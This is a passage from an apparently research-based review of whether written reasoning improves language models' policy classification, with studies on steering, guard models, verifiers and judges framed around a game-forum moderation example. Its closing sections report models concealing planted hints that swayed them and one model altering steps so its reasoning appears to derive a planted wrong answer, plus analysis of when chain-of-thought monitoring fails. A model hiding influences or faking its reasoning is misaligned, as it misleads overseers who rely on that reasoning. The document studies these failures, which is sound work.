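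The same method had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason. On anachronisms, a probe could predict the model's answer with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering along the probe's direction flipped barely more answers than a random push. Cox and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason rely more on the text. Another possible explanation is the model's architecture. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering tests because its architecture needs a different technique. The two models they did steer were also trained to reason, and steering changed many of their decisions.

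### Rotating one hidden state

A result from November 2026 seems to favor the weights. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) changed no weights and altered only one hidden state, the list of activations at the last token of the prompt in a late layer. Averaged over 25 tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with a direct prompt from 46 to 85 percent, compared with 69 percent for chain of thought. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy with a direct prompt rose from 52 to 86 percent, compared with 77 percent for chain of thought.

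To find the right change for a question, they first let the model reason and saved its hidden state at every token, about 185 states per question for Llama. Then they inserted each saved state into a run with the direct prompt and checked the resulting answer against the answer key. States that produced the correct answer went into one group and the rest into another. With $c^+$ and $c^-$ as the averages of the two groups, they computed a direction $d$ and turned the direct prompt's state $z$ to point along it, keeping its length:

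$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^- \qquad\qquad z' = \lVert z\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

Each direction therefore depends on its question's reasoning and correct answer. Suppose some of the saved states for the harbor map post lead to "remove" and others to "keep". If the correct answer is "remove", the method averages the states that lead to "remove", and the model will probably answer "remove". It would probably have answered "keep" if the answer key had listed that instead. On a task with two labels, the direction may contain little more than the answer.

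Results on Causal Judgement, a yes-or-no task, fit this explanation. A probe could barely distinguish Qwen's successful states from its failed ones across questions (AUROC 0.52), so the successful states had no obvious shared feature. Yet the directions raised accuracy from 56 to 86 percent. We would expect this if each state simply pushes the model toward "yes" or "no" and the right states are selected using the answer key.

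The comparison with chain of thought is also unequal, because chain of thought got one attempt per question and no answer key. With the key, one could also sample many reasoning texts and keep one that reaches the correct answer. To make the method useful on new questions, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over each task, which left Llama's accuracy at 46 percent. Predicting the direction from the direct prompt didn't help either. A forum can't use the method as it stands, because it would need a post's correct label before classifying it.

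The experiment shows that a model's last layers can often produce the right answer if they receive the right activations, even on questions where the direct prompt and chain of thought both fail. It doesn't show that the weights can produce those activations without the reasoning, because the reasoning generated them. The rotated model also still wrote steps when it needed to calculate. Llama used 3 tokens per question on true-or-false logic expressions, but 39 on grade-school math and 55 on longer arithmetic.

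### Which tasks depend on the reasoning

The evidence that reasoning determines the answer is strongest for math. Models forced to answer early usually give a different answer than they do after finishing their reasoning. Errors introduced before the commitment boundary often carry through to the end, and models keep writing out calculations even when their activations are steered toward the right answer. The same pattern often holds for multi-step logic and science questions that the model couldn't have answered directly.

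When models choose between tools or judge whether social behavior is acceptable, they have mostly settled on an answer before they write their reasoning. The same is probably true when general-purpose models label plainly positive or negative film reviews, although redundant sentences in the reasoning could hide some dependence on it. It is also true for most prompts when models decide whether to refuse, but reasoning changes the usual outcome for up to 30 percent of prompts.

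Labels that require weighing conflicting clues fall in between, as do judgments about sports, where replacing the reasoning with dots changed about a quarter of the correct answers. The effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1's topic labels depended on single sentences of its reasoning far more than its sentiment labels did. Deletions rarely changed Claude Opus's answers, except on the artificial reviews with conflicting clues.

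None of these experiments gave a model a written policy with exceptions like the forum's. The forum could run such a test by making the model give a label after each sentence of its reasoning and looking at the posts whose label changes. If the label tends to change right after the sentence that applies the "unless" clause, and deleting that sentence changes it back, the model is using its reasoning to apply the rule.

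## Policies the model has not seen

When the forum rewrites its policy on cheating, it needs a classifier that can apply the new text before anyone has labeled posts under it. Han and colleagues tested whether a model can do this from its weights alone or needs to reason. Their model is a Korean business assistant with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned to handle requests under written company policies.

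For each request, the model chooses one of seven actions. It can answer from the policy, ask for a missing fact, ask the customer to confirm a step with side effects, call one software tool, call several, pass the case to a human, or refuse. This is a classification task, and the policy in the prompt determines the correct label.

### Familiar policies

Han and colleagues first compared two setups on 2,800 requests of the kind the model had seen in training. In one, the model reasoned and then wrote its action as a short JSON record. In the other, reasoning was off and the model produced a single token that stood for the action.

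| | Reasoning, then JSON | No reasoning, one token |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.46% | 94.14% |
| Decisions that changed between restarts | 3.00% | 0.29% |
| Median tokens per request | 542 | 1 |
| Median time per request | 8.9 seconds | 0.085 seconds |

The study found no detectable difference in accuracy between the two setups. On a stricter subset of 2,414 requests, the order reversed and reasoning led by 0.11 points. These results don't prove that the setups are equally accurate, because the study included no equivalence test.

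The difference in stability is much clearer. Restarting the same model on the same hardware changed about ten times as many decisions when the model reasoned, or about 300 per 10,000 messages instead of 29. The setups differ in output format as well as in reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show which caused the instability, but two runs have far more chances to diverge over 542 tokens than over one.

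### A hidden policy that computes the labels

To test unfamiliar policies, Han and colleagues needed labels they could defend as correct. They first had two commercial models label requests based on real laws and company rules, but the models often disagreed, so the researchers computed the labels instead.

Each case starts as a list of facts, such as whether the request needs live data, whether a required detail is missing, and whether the policy prohibits the request. A program checks rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies determines the correct action, which is the case's label. Other language models then write the policy, the session notes and the customer's request from these facts, without seeing the label. The model under test sees only this text, so the program that computes the label is a hidden policy.

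Because the text might not express the facts, two further models had to recover them from it, and a third looked for a reading under which another action would be correct. Han and colleagues dropped the items that failed these checks and kept 300.

The set includes 30 counterfactual pairs, in which changing one condition changes the correct action. In one pair, a customer asks how a life insurance claim is going. In the first version, the notes list the claim's status as "Not specified", so the model should call the tool that looks it up. In the second, the notes list the status as document review in progress and mark it as the latest value, retrieved during the current consultation, so the model should answer without calling the tool. Every other line is the same. A model that looks up the status whenever a customer asks about a claim gets the first version right and the second one wrong.

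### What reasoning adds on unfamiliar policies

On these 300 items, reasoning made a large difference.

| Measure and output format | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action, one token | 70.7% | 88.0% |
| Correct action, JSON | 70.7% | 85.3% |
| Both members of a pair correct, one token | 36.7% | 80.0% |
| Both members of a pair correct, JSON | 46.7% | 76.7% |

With one-token output, reasoning added 17.3 points (95 percent interval 12.3 to 23.0). It added 43.3 points on pairs, so without reasoning the model often missed the one line that mattered. Always choosing the most common action would score 29.7 percent.

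In their first run, Han and colleagues compared JSON output with reasoning (85.3 percent) to one-token output without reasoning (70.7 percent), so the output format seemed to account for the gap of about 15 points. With reasoning off, the two formats score the same. A company that dropped both JSON and reasoning to save money could easily blame the format change for accuracy it lost by removing reasoning.

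Han and colleagues also built the unfamiliar set around difficult boundaries between actions, so some of the benefit may come from harder cases rather than unfamiliar policies. Testing equally difficult cases under familiar policies would separate the two effects.

A check in a later experiment suggests that the model doesn't simply copy the conclusion of its reasoning. When Han and colleagues added a sentence with a wrong action to the end of a finished reasoning text, the one-token answer matched that action only 10.3 percent of the time. The rest of the text, or the policy itself, usually outweighed the false conclusion.

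### Training on the boundaries instead

Reasoning might help because a single pass can't carry out enough dependent steps, or because training never taught the model these distinctions. In the second case, better training data should reduce the need to reason.

Han and colleagues trained new copies of the model on extra pairs of examples that differ in one relevant fact. The pairs covered three boundaries: whether to answer or call a tool, whether to call a tool or ask for confirmation, and whether information is missing. Control copies trained on the same number of tokens of random business data. Neither group got extra examples of a fourth boundary, between refusing a request and passing it to a human. The table shows accuracy without reasoning, averaged over three training runs, with a small trained layer choosing the action.

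| Boundary | Random extra data | Boundary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer or call a tool | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| Call a tool or ask for confirmation | 55.2% | 75.2% |
| Missing information | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Refuse or pass to a human (no extra examples) | 66.7% | 71.1% |

Two of the three trained boundaries improved by 17 to 20 points, so a single pass can make many of these decisions after suitable training. The untrained boundary improved by 4.4 points, with an interval of −3.7 to 12.6. Han and colleagues therefore detected no transfer, but 45 items are too few to rule out a moderate amount. For the forum, this suggests that training on labeled pairs about the "unless" clause would teach the model that clause and perhaps little about the next one.

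The boundary pairs also contained many more cases where the right action was to call one tool (37.8 percent, against 11.1 percent in the random data), so the model may partly have learned to call tools more often. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the copies trained on pairs still scored 5.8 points higher on average than a second control group with the same mix of labels, though they did not lead in one of the three runs.

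### Partial substitutes

Han and colleagues then tested both groups of copies with reasoning off and on. They read out the action differently this time, so the figures don't match the previous table exactly.

| Extra training data | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.1% | 88.7% | 16.6 points |
| Boundary pairs | 75.2% | 86.9% | 11.7 points |

If the benefits of better data and reasoning simply added up, the copies trained on boundary pairs would have reached $75.2 + 16.6 = 91.8$ percent with reasoning. They reached 86.9. The difference between the two gains is the interaction:

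$$11.7 - 16.6 = -4.9 \text{ points}$$

The interaction between boundary pairs and reasoning was negative in all three pairs of training runs, with an interval of −8.1 to −1.7. Han and colleagues call them "partial substitutes", meaning that each helps less when the other is present. Boundary pairs are most useful to a company that can't afford to let its model reason, but they don't replace reasoning, since even the better-trained copies were far more accurate with it.

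The interaction could partly come from a ceiling. If a few items are too unclear for any version of the model to score much above 88.7 percent, both groups reach the same limit and the better-trained group loses its lead. That lead was 3.1 points with reasoning off, and a shared ceiling can shrink it to zero but can't reverse it, so a ceiling explains at most 3.1 of the 4.9 points. The other 1.8 points require boundary training to have made reasoning models worse, and the three pairs of runs give conflicting results on whether it did. One setup in an abandoned follow-up experiment reached 91.0 percent, so the limit, if there is one, is probably a little higher than 88.7 percent.

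To check whether the results depended on the wording, Han and colleagues had open-weight models write new text for the same scenarios, of which 248 passed every check. On the new text, reasoning added 21.8 points. The interaction between training and reasoning was −3.4, with an interval of −6.8 to 0.1. Because the interval includes zero, the interaction did not replicate by their own rule. The benefit of reasoning on these policies is well supported, but the idea that training and reasoning substitute for each other is tentative.

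Both versions share the same scenarios, though, and all the results come from one Korean model and one family of constructed policies. A real company's policies are longer and vaguer, and their authors may disagree about what they mean.

### When the model is confident and wrong

Han and colleagues also tried a router that turns reasoning on only when the model's confidence in its direct answer is below a threshold. They used familiar requests to set the threshold at 0.978. On the unfamiliar policies, the router turned reasoning on for half of the items, and accuracy was 85.7 percent.

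Reasoning on a random half of the items should give about 79 percent, so the model's confidence is informative. But the router still falls 2.3 points short of the 88.0 percent that always reasoning gives, because the model is often wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar boundaries. In the insurance example, a model might be almost certain that it should look up the claim because that was right for most similar requests in training. Its confidence would reflect those old cases, not the new line in the notes, so the router would skip reasoning on a request that needed it. A higher threshold would catch more of these errors but save less computation.

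Disagreement among several low-compute classifiers may be a better predictor of whether reasoning would help than one model's confidence. Its AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.743 for confidence. Han and colleagues found this while exploring the same 300 items, so they present it only as a hypothesis to test on a new set.

### Policies in the prompt and policies in the weights

The best-known guard model built for new policies is gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests it with several policies in one prompt and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets the label right under every policy.

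| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal version) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

In the table, the safeguard models scored 11 to 14 points higher than the general models they started from, so training matters even for a model that reads the policy in its prompt and reasons about it. OpenAI developed the approach by rewarding a model for matching experts' judgments on policy labeling. Much of the skill of applying a policy is therefore in the weights. All of these are reasoning models, so the table doesn't show what reasoning adds.

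OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and recommends considering one for "more complex risks". This is somewhat surprising, because complexity is usually an argument for reasoning. Some complex distinctions may be easier to show with examples than to write down. OpenAI gives no figures for the comparison, so we can't tell how many labels a forum would need before a dedicated classifier did better. Reasoning at this scale also takes a lot of compute. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16 percent of total compute for safety reasoning, even though it uses small classifiers to decide which content to review.

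A dedicated classifier has a clear weakness when the rules change. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compared guard models on PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether they can tell if a web agent's actions violate a given policy. ShieldGemma-9B and Llama Guard 3, both trained on fixed categories of harm, had F1 scores of 34.7 and 59.5, while DynaGuard-4B, which reads the policy, scored 77.0. However, the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which also learned fixed categories but reasons before giving its verdict, scored 77.6. Qwen3-4B, a general model, read the same policies and scored only 53.5, so putting the policy in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model applies it well.

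### Removing the rule

A simple way to test whether a guard follows its policy is to delete only the rule that a message breaks. If the forum drops its rule about explaining cheats, the guard should allow the post about the harbor map.

Li, Zhao and Xiao ran this test. Qwen3-4B correctly switched its verdict to "safe" in 64 percent of cases without thinking and 82 percent with it. Thinking also improved its detection of violations when the rule was present, raising F1 from 26.9 to 55.1, so it did not simply make the model more lenient. DynaGuard-8B, which had been trained on many written policies, switched in only 36 percent of cases and often condemned content that no remaining rule prohibited. Its accuracy also fell by 7.4 points when the researchers changed the order of the rules.

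A guard that doesn't reason can be trained to rely more on its policy. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter classifier that reads a policy and a text and outputs only 0 or 1. For topics such as hate speech, they wrote policies that ranged from very permissive to very strict. Because the same text had opposite labels under different policies, a model couldn't learn the labels by memorizing which texts are bad.

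On texts and policy versions it had not seen, CoPE's F1 was 91 percent for hate speech and 88 percent for self-harm, compared with 87 and 88 percent for GPT-4o. But the new policies were variations on seven familiar topics, and Chakrabarti and colleagues had revised them until they were unusually clear. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. Most of CoPE's training labels came from a GPT-4-based tool that reasoned in several passes, so written reasoning contributed to its training too.

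### Short answers that beat reasoning

The strongest evidence against reasoning on changed policies comes from images. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built a test in which nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. A medical policy may allow a nude image that a family policy blocks. They trained guards on pairs with the same image $x$ under a policy $P^+$ that forbids it and a policy $P^-$ that allows it. With $s$ as the model's score for "block" and $m$ as a set margin, one part of the training loss is

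$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - [\,s(x, P^+) - s(x, P^-)\,]\bigr)$$

This term is zero only when the image scores at least $m$ higher under the policy that forbids it. Since the image is the same, the model has to react to the policy. Without this term, the average F1 of the 7-billion-parameter guard fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

The table shows results on 12 policies that were not in the training data. The pair score is the average share of same-image pairs on which the model gets both labels right.

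| Model | Accuracy | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, thinking off | 54.7% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, thinking on | 63.2% | 23.3 |
| 7B guard, trained to think | 63.0% | 46.8 |
| 7B guard, trained to give short answers | 69.9% | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no special training | 78.3% | 55.9 |

Thinking helped the general model, as in the enterprise study, but the guard trained to answer in a few tokens beat the one trained to think. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the thinking guard's final training stage used reinforcement learning and the short-answer guard's used the pair method. After the first stage, in which both learned from ordinary examples, the short-answer guard was more accurate at 7 billion parameters (67.2 against 63.0 percent) but not at 3 billion (60.7 against 61.5).

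The short-answer guard's accuracy also fell from 86.3 percent on familiar policies to 69.9 percent on new ones. Gemini had no such drop and was more accurate on the new policies, though its lower pair score means it was less consistent when only the policy changed. Training on contrasting policies therefore transfers to some extent. The enterprise study may have missed such transfer because its extra examples never covered the untrained boundary, a distinction between two actions, whereas Song and colleagues' new policies covered familiar kinds of risk.

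Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that can answer immediately or first check the content against each rule. When it checked the rules first, it was 74.15 percent accurate under changed policies, compared with 64.65 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. The guard had also trained on examples in which the same content gets different labels under different rules, so reasoning may account for only part of the 9.5-point lead.

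Benchmarks for new policies also vary a lot in difficulty. The 4-billion-parameter guard model in *AdaGuard* (2026) writes an analysis and then names the rules that an AI agent broke. It scored 89.30 percent on one of these benchmarks and 71.82 percent on another.

### Exceptions and invented concepts

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes a policy hard to apply by pairing 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels. The first level has about 16 separate rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions that link the rules, and the third expresses a similar structure in invented concepts that no model can know from training. The model must name every rule that the conversation breaks. The table shows how often it named exactly the right rules, either from the full policy or by judging one rule at a time with the relevant context already sorted out.

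| Model and method | Separate rules | Linked rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, full policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The scores understate how often the models judge individual rules correctly, because a single mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. GPT-5.5's disagreement with the correct lists works out to roughly 4 percent of rules at each of the first two levels and 6 to 9 percent at the third. Much of its drop from 54.0 to 35.3 percent therefore comes from having 29 rules to get right instead of 16, although many of the added rules may be easy to dismiss. Language models wrote the conversations, policies and labels. Experts agreed with more than 90 percent of the labels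 they reviewed, but even a few wrong labels would cause some correct lists to be marked wrong.

More reasoning helped mainly at the harder levels. Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high and measured the change with a score that allows small mistakes. The score barely changed for separate rules, but rose by 5.5 points for linked rules and 14.5 for invented concepts. Both settings use reasoning, so the full benefit over a direct answer could be larger. These results fit those of the enterprise study.

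With linked rules, most models made more mistakes on exceptions than on any other kind of rule. They often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, and overlooked other details that ruled it out. On the forum, a model could treat the post as a permitted report because it includes "Please fix this", without checking whether the post gives enough detail to copy the cheat.

gpt-oss-safeguard's score on linked rules rose from 2.0 to 42.3 percent when it judged one rule at a time. The model could apply most of the rules but could not keep track of the whole policy, even with its reasoning on. A forum with a long policy could likewise call the model once for each rule and its exceptions. Someone would first have to work out which exceptions belong to which rule, and a 30-rule policy would need 30 calls for every post.

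## Written reasoning as a means of verification

Suppose the player whose post about the harbor map was removed files an appeal. A moderator wants to know whether "remove" was the right label and why the model chose it. Supporters of written reasoning make three claims about such checks: that a model judges more accurately when it reasons in writing, that reasoning lets it catch its own wrong first labels, and that people or other models can check a label by reading the reasoning. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a model could judge more accurately after reasoning but omit from its written reasoning whatever influenced its choice of label.

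### How a verifier uses a critique

A verifier is a model that judges whether a proposed answer is correct. The usual kind, a scoring verifier, reads the question $q$ and the answer $a$ in one pass and outputs a number $z$, which a standard function turns into a probability. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to write a critique $v$ first and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. They sampled $K = 32$ critiques and averaged the probability of "Yes":

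$$s_{\text{score}} = \sigma\bigl(z(q,a)\bigr) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{critique}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes}\mid q,a,v_k)$$

In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20 percent off for buying both. The proposed solution put the price of the pair at $8 instead of $16. The scoring verifier gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The other verifier recalculated the price in its critique and gave the solution a probability of 0.0015.

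Such cases were not typical. The paper's best-known gains, such as a rise from 37.9 to 53.5 percent on abstract algebra, come from picking the best of 32 solutions instead of taking a single unchecked one. Picking with a scoring verifier already reached 50.0 percent, so the critiques added 3.5 points. On elementary mathematics they added half a point. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without a critique did about as well as the scoring verifier or slightly better, so most of the gain over the scoring verifier came from the critiques. The model that wrote the training critiques was shown a correct reference solution, and verifiers trained on critiques written without one were clearly worse.

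### Critiques outside mathematics

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) compares four kinds of verifier, trained from the same base models, on 14 subjects, including law and health. Two kinds only gave scores, one for the whole solution and one for each step. The other two wrote critiques, one of the whole solution and one of each step. The verifier that critiqued the whole solution did best overall, and the one that critiqued each step did worst.

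Checking every step compounds the verifier's errors, because rejecting a single step rejects the whole solution. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 2 percent of good steps and its mistakes are independent. A sound solution with 30 steps then has only a $0.98^{30}$, or about 55 percent, chance of passing. Some solutions also recover from an early mistake, which a verifier that stops at the first error can't detect. In a set of math problems with human labels for every step, 15.3 percent of solutions contained a wrong step but ended in the right answer.

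The same arithmetic applies to a forum that checks each post against 30 rules one at a time and removes it if any check finds a violation. With a 2 percent false alarm rate per rule, the forum would remove about 45 percent of its harmless posts. Judging rules separately helped models name the right rules in the tests on linked rules, but each check has to be very reliable.

Writing a whole-solution critique took 0.0571 seconds per solution, about 114 times as long as the 0.0005 seconds for a score. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared other ways to use the same compute. On problems from a 2025 math competition, a majority vote over 32 solutions was right 66.6 percent of the time. Picking the highest-scoring solution was right 60.8 percent of the time, and combining the scores with the vote raised this to 69.1 percent.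 At equal running times, the combination beat a critique-writing verifier by up to 15.3 percentage points. The critique-writing verifier was more accurate only at large compute budgets.

That comparison is about compute and doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the scoring verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and the critique writer had 32 billion. The result also depends on using the saved compute to generate more candidate solutions. A moderator has one post to judge and can't generate better ones, so the forum would not gain in the same way.

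Small models may be unable to write useful critiques. *Think Twice* (2025) compares published reward models, which score responses to train or select a chatbot's output. Reasoning reward models outperformed scoring ones only above about 14 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model did worse than even weak scoring models, though the models differed in much besides reasoning. Size alone is also not enough. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training a critique-writing reward model failed with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama and succeeded only with a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned.

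Scoring models seem to do best on familiar data. In *GRAM* (2025), a scoring reward model did better on test data similar to its training set, while a generative one did better on a different benchmark. This resembles the pattern for familiar and unfamiliar policies. But a generative model can output a verdict without writing a critique, so its advantage may come from its training objective rather than from written reasoning.

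### Model judges with reasoning on and off

Companies also use general-purpose models as judges, without training them as verifiers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses, with thinking off and on. They also gave the judge a written rubric with thinking off. The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model.

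| Kind of comparison | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking off, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Hard chat comparisons | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Math and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

Thinking helped most where the judge could check something, such as a calculation or a line of code. On safety, thinking added 3.5 points and the rubric added 11.2. The rubric described what a correct refusal looks like and when refusing is a mistake, so this judge seems to have needed criteria more than time to think. At 1.7 billion parameters, thinking added almost nothing on safety, while the rubric added 13 points. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) scored below 50 percent on safety with either thinking or the rubric.

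The main comparison doesn't include a rubric with thinking on. A forum would most want to know about this combination, because its cheating policy is already a rubric. These results suggest that a forum should first put its policy in the prompt, and that reasoning may then help where the policy is hard to apply.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison on three benchmarks with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning again improved judgments of math and code the most, but it helped little and sometimes hurt on safety and factual knowledge. When they read individual cases, they found that reasoning could mislead a judge by introducing irrelevant considerations.

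Thinking had almost no effect on how much models agreed overall in their moral judgments. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five frontier models with and without thinking, using a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when all the models agree. Overall agreement was 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other. On 21 scenarios that the models disputed, thinking raised agreement from 0.08 to 0.23, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The amount of thinking ranged from an average of 33 tokens per question for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so some models barely used the mode.

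Agreement doesn't make a moral verdict correct, but inconsistency is a fault whatever the right answer is. With thinking on, three of the five models were less likely to change their verdicts when a person's demographic details changed, and none were more likely to. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of two responses, their 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict 83.4 percent of the time with thinking off and 91.3 percent with it on. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy items, but on hard ones a few of the strongest judges stayed as consistent or became slightly more so.

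### GuardReasoner's accuracy claims

The case for reasoning in guard models rests heavily on GuardReasoner, the model whose training data Na used. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, report an average F1 of 84.09 for their 8-billion-parameter version across 13 test sets. They put its lead at 20.84 points over LLaMA Guard 3, which has the same base model, and 5.74 over GPT-4o with a chain-of-thought prompt. (The averages in their own table give 5.47.)

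Neither lead is much evidence about the effect of reasoning. LLaMA Guard 3 was trained on different data, and GPT-4o declined to process 36.81 percent of the requests, which Liu and colleagues counted as verdicts of "harmful" or "refusal". WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard that gives labels without reasoning, is a more informative comparison. It scored 81.96, about 2 points behind GuardReasoner, but GuardReasoner's training data included WildGuard's and three other collections.

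Liu and colleagues also trained label-only versions of their own model, which should be the cleanest comparison. The table shows F1 for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

| Training | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, WildGuard data only | 74.29 | 74.74 | 87.65 | 78.89 |
| Labels, all four collections | 66.13 | 79.75 | 56.57 | 67.48 |
| Reasoning, all four collections | 80.35 | 80.03 | 89.64 | 83.34 |
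| Reasoning, plus extra training on hard cases | 81.09 | 80.97 | 90.06 | 84.04 |

When trained on all four collections, the model with reasoning led the label-only model by almost 16 points. But most of that gap comes from the label-only model's refusal score, which fell by 31 points when the researchers added data. The two models scored nearly the same on harmful responses. The added collections may have lacked good refusal labels, or something else may have gone wrong in that training run. Na's results support this suspicion. At 1 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues' label-only model averaged 74.71, while Na's scored 81.42 with GuardReasoner's training data and matched the version with reasoning. Reasoning could still have a smaller advantage at 8 billion parameters.

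### How often reasoning corrects or spoils an answer

Higher accuracy with reasoning means only that it fixed more answers than it broke. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong with reasoning off, $c$ the share of those that reasoning corrects, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The share of wrong answers with reasoning on is then

$$e' = e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

Neither term can be negative, so the two error rates give a minimum for corrections and a maximum for spoiled answers:

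$$c \ge 1 - \frac{e'}{e} \qquad\qquad s \le \frac{e'}{1-e}$$

The table applies these limits to the 4-billion-parameter judge and to Han and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar policies.

| Task | Wrong, reasoning off | Wrong, reasoning on | Wrong answers corrected, at least | Right answers spoiled, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging math and code | 22.9% | 3.9% | 83% | 5% |
| Judging hard chat comparisons | 39.9% | 21.2% | 47% | 35% |
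| Judging safety | 15.8% | 12.3% | 22% | 15% |
| Applying unfamiliar policies | 29.3% | 12.0% | 59% | 17% |

On math and code, the judge must have corrected most of its mistakes and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. The safety figures are consistent with a much wider range of behavior. The judge could have corrected 22 percent of its mistakes and kept all its right answers, but it could also have corrected every mistake and changed 15 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. The difference matters to the forum because the second kind of judge would improve greatly if it could tell when to keep its first verdict.

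Direct counts of the errors that reasoning corrects and creates are better where they exist. In Apple's tests on safety, Llama 3 8B's reasoning corrected 64 percent of its false alarms and created far fewer new ones. But those counts cover only harmless examples, and a model that became more lenient would also clear many false alarms. A full count would include the harmful messages that the model caught or missed only when it reasoned.

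Such a study would also need a control for chance. If the model samples its output, two runs with reasoning off can give different labels, and some of those changes will look like corrections. Researchers could repeat the run with reasoning off and subtract the number of changes this produces from the number seen with reasoning on.

Dhoot tested self-correction with misleading hints, using the open model Olmo 3. He took 100 exam questions that the model could usually answer and planted a wrong answer in the text around each one. He then compared versions of the model from four stages of its training. In three of them, reasoning made the model less likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 8 to 13 percentage points. Reasoning made no clear difference in the version from the stage that trains on preferred and rejected responses. When that version followed a hint, it often changed a constant or dropped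 a minus sign partway through, so that its written steps appeared to derive the planted answer.

### When a model can't do without its reasoning

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning doesn't have to contain the real grounds for its answer unless the model needs more than one pass to find it. In that case, the intermediate results have to go through the text, where a reader should be able to see them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emmons and colleagues attributed earlier failures of monitoring to tasks that didn't need written reasoning. When Emmons and colleagues ran experiments on tasks that did need it, monitoring worked perfectly or almost perfectly.

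Dhoot repeated the main comparison with eleven models and found the same effect. The models readily followed simple hints, including wrong ones. When a hint was useful only after some calculation, they wrote the calculation out, which showed that they were using the hint.

Anthropic researchers had reported in 2025 that models often leave out hints that swayed them. The two findings are compatible if the omitted hints were simple. An answer that sits in a tag next to the question takes no calculation to use, and Dhoot used hints of this kind on Olmo 3. Of the responses that followed the planted answer, 43 percent concealed its influence after supervised training, and more than half did after preference training. (The concealment rate was higher still before any of this training, but mostly because the model rambled or wrote its reasoning after the answer.)

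For moderation, the simple hints are the more worrying comparison. If the forum's model is harsher on new accounts, it can use an account's age in a single pass, as easily as it could copy a planted answer, so the necessity argument gives no reason to expect its written reasoning to mention age.

### Necessary reasoning that still omits an influence

Bürger and colleagues argue that even necessary reasoning can hide such an influence, because a task can require written steps that have nothing to do with it. They distinguish four levels:

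- At level 0, the model may not need reasoning for the answer at all.
- At level 1, it needs reasoning for the answer, but the influence can enter separately.
- At level 2, the influence can't be separated from the reasoning, though it may only tilt many steps slightly.
- At level 3, the influence itself takes several steps in a row, mainly devoted to it.

In the long thread where players keep swapping accounts, the model may need to write out who holds the banned account, but a poster's rude tone could still affect its final label without appearing anywhere in its reasoning, which would be level 1. If the model favored members of one clan and had to work out from the thread who belonged to it, that would be closer to level 3, where Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work once the influence takes enough steps.

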